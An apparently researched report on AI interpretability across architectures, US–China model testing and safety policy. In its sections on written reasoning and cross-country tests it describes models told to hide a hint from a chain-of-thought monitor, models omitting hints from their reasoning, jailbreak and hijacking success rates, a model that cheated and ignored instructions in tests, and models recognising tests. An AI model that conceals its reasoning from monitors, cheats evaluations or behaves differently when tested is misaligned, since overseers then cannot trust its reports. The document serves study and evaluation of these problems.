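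Looking up one word in a list of eight is a very easy task, but the mechanism still became harder to trace as models grew. In the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, patching any single block failed to redirect the answer. Patching worked only when the researchers identified the right five blocks and transplanted them together.

The second study, *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026), used a cruder method. It switched off all the layers or paths of one type in hybrid models and measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, so lower is better.

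| Model | Intact | Without standard attention | Without linear attention or Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 7.6 | 625 | 268,337 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | 5.6 | 17.7 | 295 |

The Qwen comparison isn't quite fair, because the model has 18 linear layers and only six standard ones, and removing a layer also removed its feed-forward network. Falcon-H1 allows a cleaner comparison because its layers run both types side by side, so the researchers could switch off one and leave everything else running. Switching off the Mamba part still did far more damage than switching off the other. On multiple-choice exam questions, though, both models fell to about chance level, whichever type they lost.

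One outlier weakens the comparison with random removal. Removing six random layers from Qwen gave an average perplexity of 41,154 over five trials, compared with 625 for removing the six attention layers. Borobia and colleagues read this as a sign that attention is relatively dispensable. But one of the random trials removed the first layer, and that trial accounts for nearly all of the average. The other four averaged about 350, which is better than the result for removing attention.

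The study also tested the *logit lens*, which reads a middle layer's activations as if they were the model's final output. The change in this reading did not predict how much a removal would hurt performance on the exam questions in either hybrid (the correlations were −0.07 and about zero). How much a layer changed the residual stream predicted the harm somewhat better. The study included no matching test on an ordinary transformer, so the logit lens may be just as poor a predictor there.

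### Comparing Chinese and American models from the inside

Instead of trying to understand one model completely, researchers can look for what differs between two. This is called *model diffing*, and its appeal is that it may turn up behaviour nobody thought to test for. The usual tool, a *crosscoder*, is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to apply it to models with different architectures. They reserved some features for each model:

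$$h^A\approx\sum_{i\in A\cup S}f_i\,d_i^A,\qquad h^B\approx\sum_{i\in B\cup S}f_i\,d_i^B$$

Here $h^A$ and $h^B$ are the two models' activations for the same text, $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $d_i$ is its direction in each model. Features in $S$ are shared, while those in $A$ or $B$ can help rebuild only one model's activations. The crosscoder had 131,072 features, with 5% reserved for each model.

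The two models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers first had to match tokens between them. One model may treat "1989" as a single token while the other splits it into "198" and "9". In that case, the researchers paired the activation at "1989" with the one at "9", where the second model has processed the whole number. This worked for about 99% of sample texts.

The first comparison was between Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. One of Qwen's own features was for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced propaganda when the feature was turned up and gave a more truthful answer when it was turned down. Narrower features concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, which turned a balanced answer into an assertion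 of American superiority.

The second comparison, between OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and a small DeepSeek model, found another Party-alignment feature in the DeepSeek model and a feature that controls copyright refusals in gpt-oss-20b. Turning up the copyright feature made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect the political features but not the copyright one, so that one is the best evidence that the method can find things nobody was looking for.

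Jiralerspong and Bricken checked whether the two main political features were each specific to one model by steering both models with each feature on 30 prompts. Each feature changed its own model's answers a great deal but barely affected the other's. They also trained a linear map between the models, without using the crosscoder, and tried to carry the features across, but the effects didn't transfer. This means that Llama has no matching direction that produces the same behaviour, though it may still know what the Party's positions are.

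The method isn't very reliable yet. Across three random starts, the broad Party-alignment feature appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared only twice. Most of the features reserved for one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The DeepSeek result is also weaker confirmation than it looks, because DeepSeek made that model by further training one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models of the same size, which may already have had the feature. The term "cross-architecture" overstates the range of the comparison, since all four models are transformers and the study did not compare any of them with a Qwen hybrid or DeepSeek V4.

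Claude, an American model, wrote the feature labels and scored the steered answers. A Chinese reviewer might accept that a feature changes Qwen's behaviour but still object to its label. If two governments ever exchanged such results, they would do better to share the steered outputs than the labels.

### How far written reasoning can be trusted

Reading what a model writes before it answers avoids most of these technical problems, provided that the model writes down what actually influenced it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested this on 12 reasoning models, eight Chinese and four American. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without help and then with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint, for example, attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and another to a stolen answer key. Models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and each time another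 AI model judged whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint as a factor.

It did in about 70% of cases. The rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 85%. The unweighted average rate was 68% for the Chinese models and 71% for the American ones, a much smaller gap than the differences within each country. Architecture doesn't explain much either. Alibaba's QwQ and the American OLMo 3.1 both have 32 billion parameters and no mixture of experts, but they scored 56% and 81%. Young found that training methods and model family predicted the rate better than size did.

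The figures depend heavily on the judging method. A second method, which combined keyword searches with a panel of three other AI judges, gave an overall rate of 83% and moved Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B from seventh place to first. An earlier study found a rate of 39% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with Young's 75%, probably in part because Young's hints were more obvious. If Chinese and American testers each used their own judge, they could disagree about the same transcripts.

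They would also need the reasoning, not just the answers. In a rough keyword count, about 88% of reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 29% of final answers did. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Reasoning in hidden states would be a more serious problem. A *looped* model allows more of it by passing each token through the same stack of layers several times before producing any output. ByteDance's Ouro-2.6B has 48 layers and normally loops four times, so each token goes through 192 layer passes.

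Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested whether written reasoning becomes less revealing as the number of loops increases. They gave the models the correct answer as a user's guess, told them to hide that they had used it, and had another model, the monitor, look for signs of it in the reasoning. The monitor's score takes into account that a model may not have needed the guess. If the guess raises accuracy from 50% to 100%, at least half of the correct answers must depend on it. A monitor that flags 30% of the correct answers then scores 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60%.

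Going from four loops to eight lowered the smaller Ouro model's score from 78% to 42% on logic puzzles and from 41% to 24% on science questions. The drop was smaller on engineering questions, and the other five tasks showed no consistent decline. Neither shorter reasoning nor a change in accuracy explained the result. With more loops, the models more often treated the guess as a check on their own work or left it out.

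A looped design isn't necessarily harder to monitor, though. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a Chinese model that loops twice, averaged 79% when told to hide the guess. Six ordinary models from Alibaba, Z.ai, Google and OpenAI ranged from 66% to 79%. These models differ in many other ways, so the Ouro experiment is a better test of looping. But it covers only one family of small models, running at up to twice their usual depth.

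The question also matters for larger models, because some people suspect that a looped design makes GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor. Wang and colleagues point out that greater ability could also be the cause, since a more capable model may need to write down less of its reasoning. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing Astra's architecture.

Reading a model's written reasoning is the only tool covered here that doesn't require access to the model's parameters, and testers would lose it if models stopped writing out their reasoning. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders might replace some of it, but someone with full access has to train them for each model. The loss would especially affect testers in another country, who may be able to get transcripts of a closed model but are very unlikely to get its parameters.

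### What it costs to start again

Most interpretability tools seem to carry over between architectures. Probes, steering, sparse autoencoders and patching all work on models with linear attention, sometimes after researchers find a new place to apply them. Attention maps are the clear exception. However, the largest model in any of these experiments on model internals had 35 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Whether the tools work on parallel residual streams and very large mixtures of experts has mostly been inferred rather than tested.

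Interpretability methods carry over between architectures, but a probe or sparse autoencoder generally has to be retrained for each new model, even one with the same architecture. Much of the cost would therefore arise even without a change of architecture. For each pair of models, Jiralerspong and Bricken needed about a day on three Nvidia H100 chips to collect activations and another day on one chip to train a crosscoder. That is about 96 chip-hours, or less than $300 at $3 an hour. Labelling the features took about 500,000 queries to Claude, which would cost $5,000 even at one cent each. These costs would be much higher for a model with a trillion parameters, but probably still small compared with the cost of training it.

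When a model has a new architecture, researchers must find out where in it to look and whether their existing checks are still valid. Mamba's storage of information one position late is a small example, and Qwen's backup routes are a more worrying one. This work takes skilled researchers, and nobody has published a good estimate of how long it takes. Open-weight releases make it easier because researchers anywhere can start on the day a model comes out.

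These results provide little evidence about whether the tools would work on agents like BIGAI's TongTong, which are supposed to act on built-in values. Barez and colleagues discuss image networks, recurrent models and diffusion models as cases beyond the standard transformer, but not agents of this kind. Someone may have tried the tools on one in work that isn't widely known. If such an agent contains neural networks, researchers could probably apply probes and patching to them. But the agent's actions change what it sees next, so researchers would have to trace a patch's effects through the simulated world and back into the agent.

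## Tests of one country's models by another, and joint tests

Behavioural tests need only a model's answers and actions, so they avoid most of the problems that a new architecture causes for interpretability tools. American and British government institutes have run such tests on Chinese models since 2025. The tested models include DeepSeek V4, which uses compressed attention, and Kimi K3, which uses linear attention in most layers. The institutes report problems with hosting, prompts and tools, but none with architecture.

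### American tests of Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its first test of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, comparing them with three OpenAI models and one Anthropic model. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions meant to divert it from its task. When CAISI used a common *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests and the American models with 8%.

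CAISI's November 2025 test of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking shows how much the language of a test can affect its result. The model went along with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and an even smaller share in Spanish and Arabic. A tester who asked only in English would have concluded that the model was fairly uncensored.

The two countries would also disagree about which scores are good. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold core socialist values. An answer that counts as censorship in the American test might therefore help a model pass a Chinese one.

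CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that summer. These scores, in per cent, come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026):

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacks on browser software) | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench (rewriting software, not public) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
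| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 |

The Chinese models nearly match the American ones on exam questions but fall well behind on long practical tasks. This may be partly because public exam questions, or close copies of them, ended up in the training data. But ExploitBench and CTF-Archive are public too, so this can't fully explain the gap. The Chinese models were probably also weaker at long tasks.

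CAISI combines such results with a method from educational testing. If model $i$ has ability $\theta_i$ and task $j$ has difficulty $\delta_j$, the probability of success is

$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}.$$

CAISI scales its ability scores so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. It gave V4 Pro 800 points and GPT-5.5 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5, which was eight months older, and the widely quoted claim that China was eight months behind is based on that comparison.

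On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched models only two months older. CAISI fixed its list of tests before seeing the results, which makes its estimate more credible than DeepSeek's. But the measured lag still depends on which tests are included. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objected that an independent index showed a roughly constant gap between the two countries, whereas CAISI found a widening one.

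An unusual architecture could distort these tests if the software running the model handled it badly, because the model would still produce sensible text but make more mistakes. CAISI downloaded the weights of both models, ran them on servers it rented with the developers' recommended settings, and checked that it could reproduce some of the developers' published scores. For V4 Pro, this check used GPQA Diamond, which has short questions. A fault that appeared only in very long texts, where compressed attention matters most, could have gone unnoticed, though there is no sign of one.

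Safety results varied between Chinese models. Publicly available hijacking attacks never succeeded against GLM-5.2, less than a year after DeepSeek's poor result. GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but it refused none of ten exploit-development tasks and answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. A determined attacker could get more from GLM-5.2 than these results show, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train the refusals away.

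### Kimi K3 and the problem of access

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, a hybrid model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after the model's release and a few days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. The institutes ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. They don't give details, but UK AISI planned to test K3 on the same basis as other open models once the weights were out, so access seems a much more likely reason than the model's linear attention.

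One test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to break into. The attack has 32 steps. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American model did so in seven. With so few attempts, one success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

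On ExploitBench, K3 never got the target to run arbitrary code, the most serious result an attacker can achieve. The leading models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks. The simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate route in, so success there doesn't mean K3 could break into a well-protected company.

Separate British tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro put them four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber ability. This fits CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 was about as capable in this area as a Claude model released four months earlier. The agreement is reassuring, although the two testers work closely together and CAISI uses British testing software.

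Later in the year, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Open weights made most of this testing possible, and Chinese testers cannot test closed American models in the same way. CAISI measured the abilities of Claude and GPT models with their outer safeguards switched off. A laboratory in Shanghai would normally get the public version at best. If that version blocked a request, the testers could not tell whether the model was able to do the task.

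### How a different setup can erase a gap

Suppose one model solves 40% of 200 tasks and another solves 52%. If the results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.40\times0.60}{200}+\frac{0.52\times0.48}{200}}\approx 0.049,$$

or about 5 percentage points. The gap of 12 points is more than twice that, with a 95% range of roughly 2 to 22 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

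Now suppose that the first model was using unfamiliar tools, and that it would score 50% with the tools its developer recommends. The gap would shrink to 2 points, which could easily be chance. If the better tools raised both scores by 10 points, the gap would remain 12. The problem is a setup that suits one model better than the other, and running more tasks doesn't fix it. With 20,000 tasks, the standard error would fall to about half a point and the testers would be much more confident in the result, but the comparison would be just as unfair.

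Effects of this size do occur. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommended. The prompt is only an instruction to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without it, GLM-5.2 would have scored below Opus 4.8 on OTIS-AIME instead of slightly above it.

A model's score on the same benchmark can differ between reports. GLM-5.2 got 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report but 24% in the joint assessment of K3, published within days of it. Neither document explains the difference. K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is 8 points if both scores come from the joint assessment, but almost 11 if GLM-5.2's score comes from CAISI's own report.

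Z.ai used another setup for the successor model. According to the model page, *GLM-5.3*, the company ran ExploitBench in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and counted every capability the model achieved in any of three revisions of a task. Suppose a task has four capabilities, and the model achieves A and B in the first revision, A and C in the second, and A and B in the third. Its average score is 50%, but its combined score is 75%. Either figure is legitimate, provided testers don't compare one model's average with another's combined score.

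Z.ai also limited the websites that the model could reach, to stop it from cheating, which is a real concern. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports on tests of GLM-5.3 by Irregular, a private security firm. The model completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, but in separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model got some of its correct answers by breaking the rules. A tester who looks only at the final answer would overestimate the model's skill and miss the cheating.

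Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. Testers in both countries now face this problem, so they have a practical reason to compare methods.

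### Chinese tests of Chinese and Western models

Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested models from both countries for much the same dangers as the Western institutes have. Its risk framework, written with Concordia AI, sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. In the laboratory's first large comparison, in July 2025, no model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and some reasoning models crossed the one for self-replication or deception. No model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks, but that result is now badly out of date given the cyber capabilities of GLM-5.3 and K3.

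Concordia also runs a platform that monitors Chinese, American and European models over time. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, and tests what models can do and how well their safeguards work.

Differences in risk categories seem to be a fairly small obstacle to testing for these severe dangers. For biological risk, the Shanghai framework prescribes WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, two benchmarks that American researchers developed. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. However, they collected the documents in April 2024, before the change of administration in Washington, and governments that share a concern may still disagree on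 how to measure it.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in July 2025. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that one model had controllable risk, three had low risk and nine had medium risk. The other two were high risk, according to Zhang and colleagues. But the academy mostly withheld the models' names, so a foreign institute can't check its own results against these. DeepSeek has also reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills, without publishing the results.

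### Joint exercises without a Chinese member

An international network of AI safety institutes, founded in November 2024, has done the broadest joint testing. Its first members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a member, and no Chinese body took part in the first three exercises.

In the first exercise, a small trial, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In the second, led by Singapore, institutes tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. The AI judges' ratings also differed from those of human reviewers,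 by amounts that varied by language, so a model could look less safe in one language partly because the AI judge was less accurate in that language.

The third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattack skills. The participants mainly wanted to know whether their methods worked, and wrote more about those than about which model did best. They had difficulties with translation, instructions and scoring.

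Chinese institutes could have helped with the Mandarin part, but they can still use the results even though they were absent. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, announced that the network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, has published a list of recommended practices. A laboratory in Shanghai can follow them without joining the network.

Chinese and Western open models also tend to be good and bad at the same languages. Andrea Wen-Yi, Unso Jo and David Mimno at Cornell University tested both groups on languages spoken in Asia, including those of Chinese minorities, and found a correlation of 0.93 between the groups' performance across languages. The one clear exception was Mandarin, which Chinese models handled better. The similarity is probably due to similar training data from the internet. It suggests that Chinese developers did not tailor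 their models to their own country's linguistic needs. Some Chinese models could not even identify Uyghur or Kazakh, although they handled French and German well. However, models with similar language skills can still differ in what they refuse to do.

### Distrust of the tester

CAISI's reports have a political purpose as well as a technical one. When the first DeepSeek results came out, CAISI published a statement in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented them as a comparison between American and "adversary AI". The centre has since changed its name. Its duties, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include evaluating "adversary" systems, looking for malign foreign influence and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. A Chinese official could reasonably doubt that such a body would publish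 results favourable to China, but it has reported that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open models, and that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

The Chinese government's best-documented replies to American criticism address the alleged distillation of American models, not particular test scores. Responding to accusations about Kimi K3, the commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies distilled American models and said distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. After US intelligence agencies made a broader accusation in September 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called on Washington to stop its "smears" and credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation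 advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

The foreign ministry took a similar position on DeepSeek before the first American tests. In February 2025 spokesperson Guo Jiakun opposed "politicizing" technology but said China was willing to cooperate on AI, as MLex's *China opposes ideological divisions, national security overreach on DeepSeek* (2025) reports. None of these statements gives a technical reason to reject the test results.

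A sceptical Chinese laboratory could check many of them itself. It has the weights of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, and ExploitBench and the testing software are public. It could not repeat PortBench or the safeguard tests, because CAISI keeps those questions private. Secrecy keeps the questions out of training data, but it also forces others to trust the tester. The tester could partly address this by publishing a digital fingerprint of the questions before the test and releasing the questions once they are no longer in use. Anyone could then confirm that the tester hadn't changed them after seeing the results.

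Sharing test methods carries some risk. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls such exchanges "delicate but doable", because working out how to test for a dangerous ability can come close to working out how to build it. A detailed biological test, for example, might teach the other side something useful for making weapons. Sheehan suggests sharing techniques that add much more to safety than to capability, and discussing only the general approach where details are too risky. Testers could still compare prompts, tool setups and scoring methods, where much of the avoidable error arises.

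### Testing an embodied agent

Every model in these tests works with text, so the results don't show whether the same methods would suit BIGAI's TongTong. The Tong Test's levels for values and abilities can't be converted into percentages on a text benchmark. The levels are a ranking, so level 4 doesn't mean twice as much ability as level 2, and ExploitBench doesn't measure preferences such as wanting to move a cup away from the edge of a table.

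Putting both kinds of test on CAISI's ability scale wouldn't make their results comparable without some link between the tests. The formula uses only the difference between a model's ability and a task's difficulty. Suppose a text model with an ability of 3 attempts a text task of difficulty 2, and an agent with an ability of 1 attempts a household task of difficulty 0. Both differences are 1, so both have a 73% chance of success. Adding 5 to the agent's ability and to the difficulty of every household task would make the agent appear far ahead of the text model. But every prediction would stay the same, so the data can't be used to determine which version is right.

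Linking the two tests would require some systems to take both. A language model could do so only with the vision and movement that the Tong Test's platform provides. If BIGAI improved the platform's vision module, the same language model might rise from level 2 to level 3, which would change the comparison between the tests.

Tests of harm are easier to transfer because they measure what happens to the attacker's chances. Testers could give the same task to two groups of people, only one of which may use the system, and compare how many succeed:

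$$\text{uplift}=P(\text{success}\mid\text{with the system})-P(\text{success}\mid\text{without it}).$$

If 30 of 100 people succeed at a task with the system and 12 of 100 succeed without it, the uplift is 18 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6 points. The calculation is the same for a chatbot, a robot or a simulated child. NIST is taking public comments on a draft guide to uplift studies until February 2027.

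For an embodied agent, the task might be to get past a locked door or mix dangerous chemicals in a simulated laboratory. Testers could also adapt hijacking tests. CAISI hides malicious instructions in emails and calendar entries, and a tester could instead put them on a note in the room or have a stranger speak them. In both cases the score would be the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wants.

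Existing cyber tests would also apply to any agent that can operate a computer. An agent that can't would score zero on ExploitBench. That score would correctly show that the agent, as tested, is no help to a hacker, but it wouldn't measure the agent's general intelligence. Testers would have to repeat the test if someone later connected the agent to a language model or gave it a keyboard.

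## What standards, safety policies and US–China talks show

Testers could adapt hijacking and uplift tests to an agent like TongTong, but whether they have to run them depends on regulation, and sharing the results with another country depends on diplomacy. Official texts are good evidence of which systems a government has decided to regulate and which dangers it is willing to name, but they don't show how strictly regulators enforce the rules. Summit announcements describe intentions that the two sides may never carry out.

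### What American and Chinese documents agree on

Siddiqui and colleagues compared the two countries' policies by reading 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in the original languages. The documents included regulations, national standards, company white papers and the reports that accompany new models. The team left out international declarations because it wanted to compare what each country tells its domestic audience.

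Researchers read the documents line by line, selected 430 passages and labelled each with the risks or governance methods it concerned. Two of them independently graded the overlap on each topic, then discussed any disagreements until they agreed on a grade. Strong overlap meant nearly all the passages agreed, moderate overlap meant partial agreement with important differences, and weak overlap meant most of the evidence pointed to different understandings.

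| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; consulting a range of groups |
| Moderate | Poor robustness; bias; lack of interpretability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

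The countries agree more about what can go wrong than about what to do. Both want users to know more about the AI systems they deal with, for example, but they agree on little of what developers should disclose. They overlap strongly on only two methods of governance, both of which require very little of anyone.

China and the United States both wanted standardised tests of AI models before and after release, but in 2024 they were testing for different things. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused on how much a model would help someone build a weapon, beyond what they could already find on the internet. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology tested for hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. A model that never gives a recipe for a hazardous chemical would pass the Chinese test, but it might still help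 a chemist fix a failed reaction by answering a series of harmless-looking questions.

This gap has since narrowed. Zhang and colleagues report that the 2025 framework from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. The change matters for shared evaluations because two countries can't usefully compare results if one has tested for objectionable language and the other for harmful outcomes.

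### The finding on interpretability

Both sides name the lack of interpretability as a problem. Siddiqui and colleagues rated the overlap as moderate because American authors are more optimistic about interpretability as a governance tool, while Chinese authors focus on opacity as an inherent problem of AI. SenseTime, a Chinese company, writes of an "interpretability risk" that comes from people's limited ability to understand algorithms. But the Chinese authors don't treat the problem as unsolvable, and China's industry ministry connects interpretability with new governance mechanisms.

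The contrast rests on thin evidence. The American texts cited all come from NIST, while the Chinese ones come from companies as well as several government bodies, so the comparison is partly between a standards agency and industry. The documents are also old for this field. Any gap in optimism is probably smaller now, since China's current five-year plan includes interpretability among its frontier AI projects, and the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have stopped aiming for complete explanations of their models.

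If it does persist, American negotiators might propose that developers use interpretability tools to show that a model is safe, and Chinese negotiators might doubt that the tools can show this. Architecture also matters most for this kind of requirement, because such a requirement would have to name tools that work on both countries' models.

The study has a more general weakness on the American side. Of the 189 American passages, 161 come from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, so the grades partly describe a policy that is no longer in force. Siddiqui and colleagues expected the new administration to keep the export controls on chips and to remain somewhat willing to negotiate with Beijing, and events in 2026 have confirmed both expectations.

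### Which systems the rules cover

A rule can depend on architecture without mentioning it, through the scope it defines or the tests it requires. None of the following texts is limited to transformers, but several contain assumptions that suit language models better than embodied agents.

| Text | Force | What it covers | Would it apply to any architecture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, China (2023) | Binding | Public services that generate content | Yes, if the system generates content |
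| AI Safety Governance Framework, China (2025 version) | Guidance | AI in general | Yes |
| GB/T 45654-2025, China | Recommended standard | Generative AI services | Yes, but its tests need content to inspect |
| Shanghai risk framework (2025) | Voluntary | General-purpose models | Mostly; forecasts must be redone for a new design |
| AI Act and Code of Practice, EU | Law and voluntary code | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Yes, though guidance favours models that produce language or images |
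| SB 53, California (2025) | Binding | Large developers of frontier models | Yes, but it assumes broad training data |
| Company safety policies | Voluntary | The company's own models | Yes; specific tests may need replacing |
| Singapore Consensus (2025) | Research agenda | General-purpose AI | Yes |

TC260's framework is the most neutral about architecture. Zhang and colleagues explain that it grades risk by how a system is used, the scale of that use and how intelligent the system is. A spiking network that controlled a power station would therefore be graded by the same criteria as a transformer doing the same job. The framework is not binding, and so far it has mainly guided the writing of standards.

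China's binding rules are narrower. Under the Interim Measures, a public generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people has to register and pass a security assessment. The standard GB/T 45654-2025 adds detail, covering 31 categories of risk and setting requirements that run from collecting training data to monitoring after release. It grew out of a 2024 TC260 document under which assessors drew at least 1,000 questions from a test bank and required acceptable content in at least 90% of the answers. Assessors can give this kind of test to an image generator or a hybrid language model, but not to a household robot that only moves objects and never speaks, because it produces no content to sample.

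The 90% mark may be reasonable for a rule about rude or politically awkward answers, but not for one about catastrophic risks. Nobody would accept a model that gave working instructions for a biological weapon one time in ten.

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its generality and its competence at a wide range of tasks. It mentions training on large amounts of data only as an example, so an agent trained in a simulated world could qualify. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give a narrower rule of thumb, under which a general-purpose model is one that was trained with a large amount of computing and can generate language or turn text into images or video. An embodied agent with neither ability might be overlooked, although the guidelines don't exclude it.

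California's SB 53 covers foundation models above a threshold of training compute and describes a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set. Zhu's programme aims to build an agent that learns a great deal from little data. If it succeeded, the agent could be very capable and still not be covered by the law. This gap comes from the approach to learning rather than the architecture, since Kimi K3's linear attention layers do not exempt it from the law.

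The Shanghai framework and the leading companies' policies share a structure known as a *frontier safety policy*, in which a developer decides in advance which dangerous abilities to test for, what result would cross a threshold, and which safeguards would follow. These decisions don't depend on how the model computes, but the Shanghai framework also recommends a step that does, which is predicting a model's abilities before training it, using *scaling laws* fitted to smaller models.

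Suppose a model's error rate on some task is 40% with one training budget and 32% with ten times as much. If every further tenfold increase also cuts the error by a fifth, increasing the larger budget a hundredfold should reduce the error to about 20%. A developer that has switched from standard to linear attention can't assume that the same rate of improvement applies. It would have to train a new set of small models and fit the curve again, but this extra work wouldn't prevent the rule from being adopted.

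The Singapore Consensus, which scientists from China, the United States and other countries drew up in 2025, sets research priorities instead of rules. It divides the research into assessing risk, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems once they are in use. All three areas could apply to any kind of AI, which may help explain why researchers with different technical views could support the document.

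Most of these texts are written as if a developer finishes a model before releasing it, so testers have a fixed system to evaluate. BIGAI describes TongTong as learning continuously. Such an agent could pass its assessment in March and behave differently by June without a new release. Requirements for monitoring after release help, as does the EU Code's call for lighter tests at set trigger points. But regulators would have to decide how much learning counts as a new system, and they will face the same question about language models that keep learning from their users.

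### Safety policies as emergency planning

Chinese officials' thinking about AI catastrophes draws little on Silicon Valley's. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Under China's Emergency Response Law, officials prepare for an emergency, watch for early signs, respond when it comes and then rebuild. TC260 has adopted the same sequence for generative AI.

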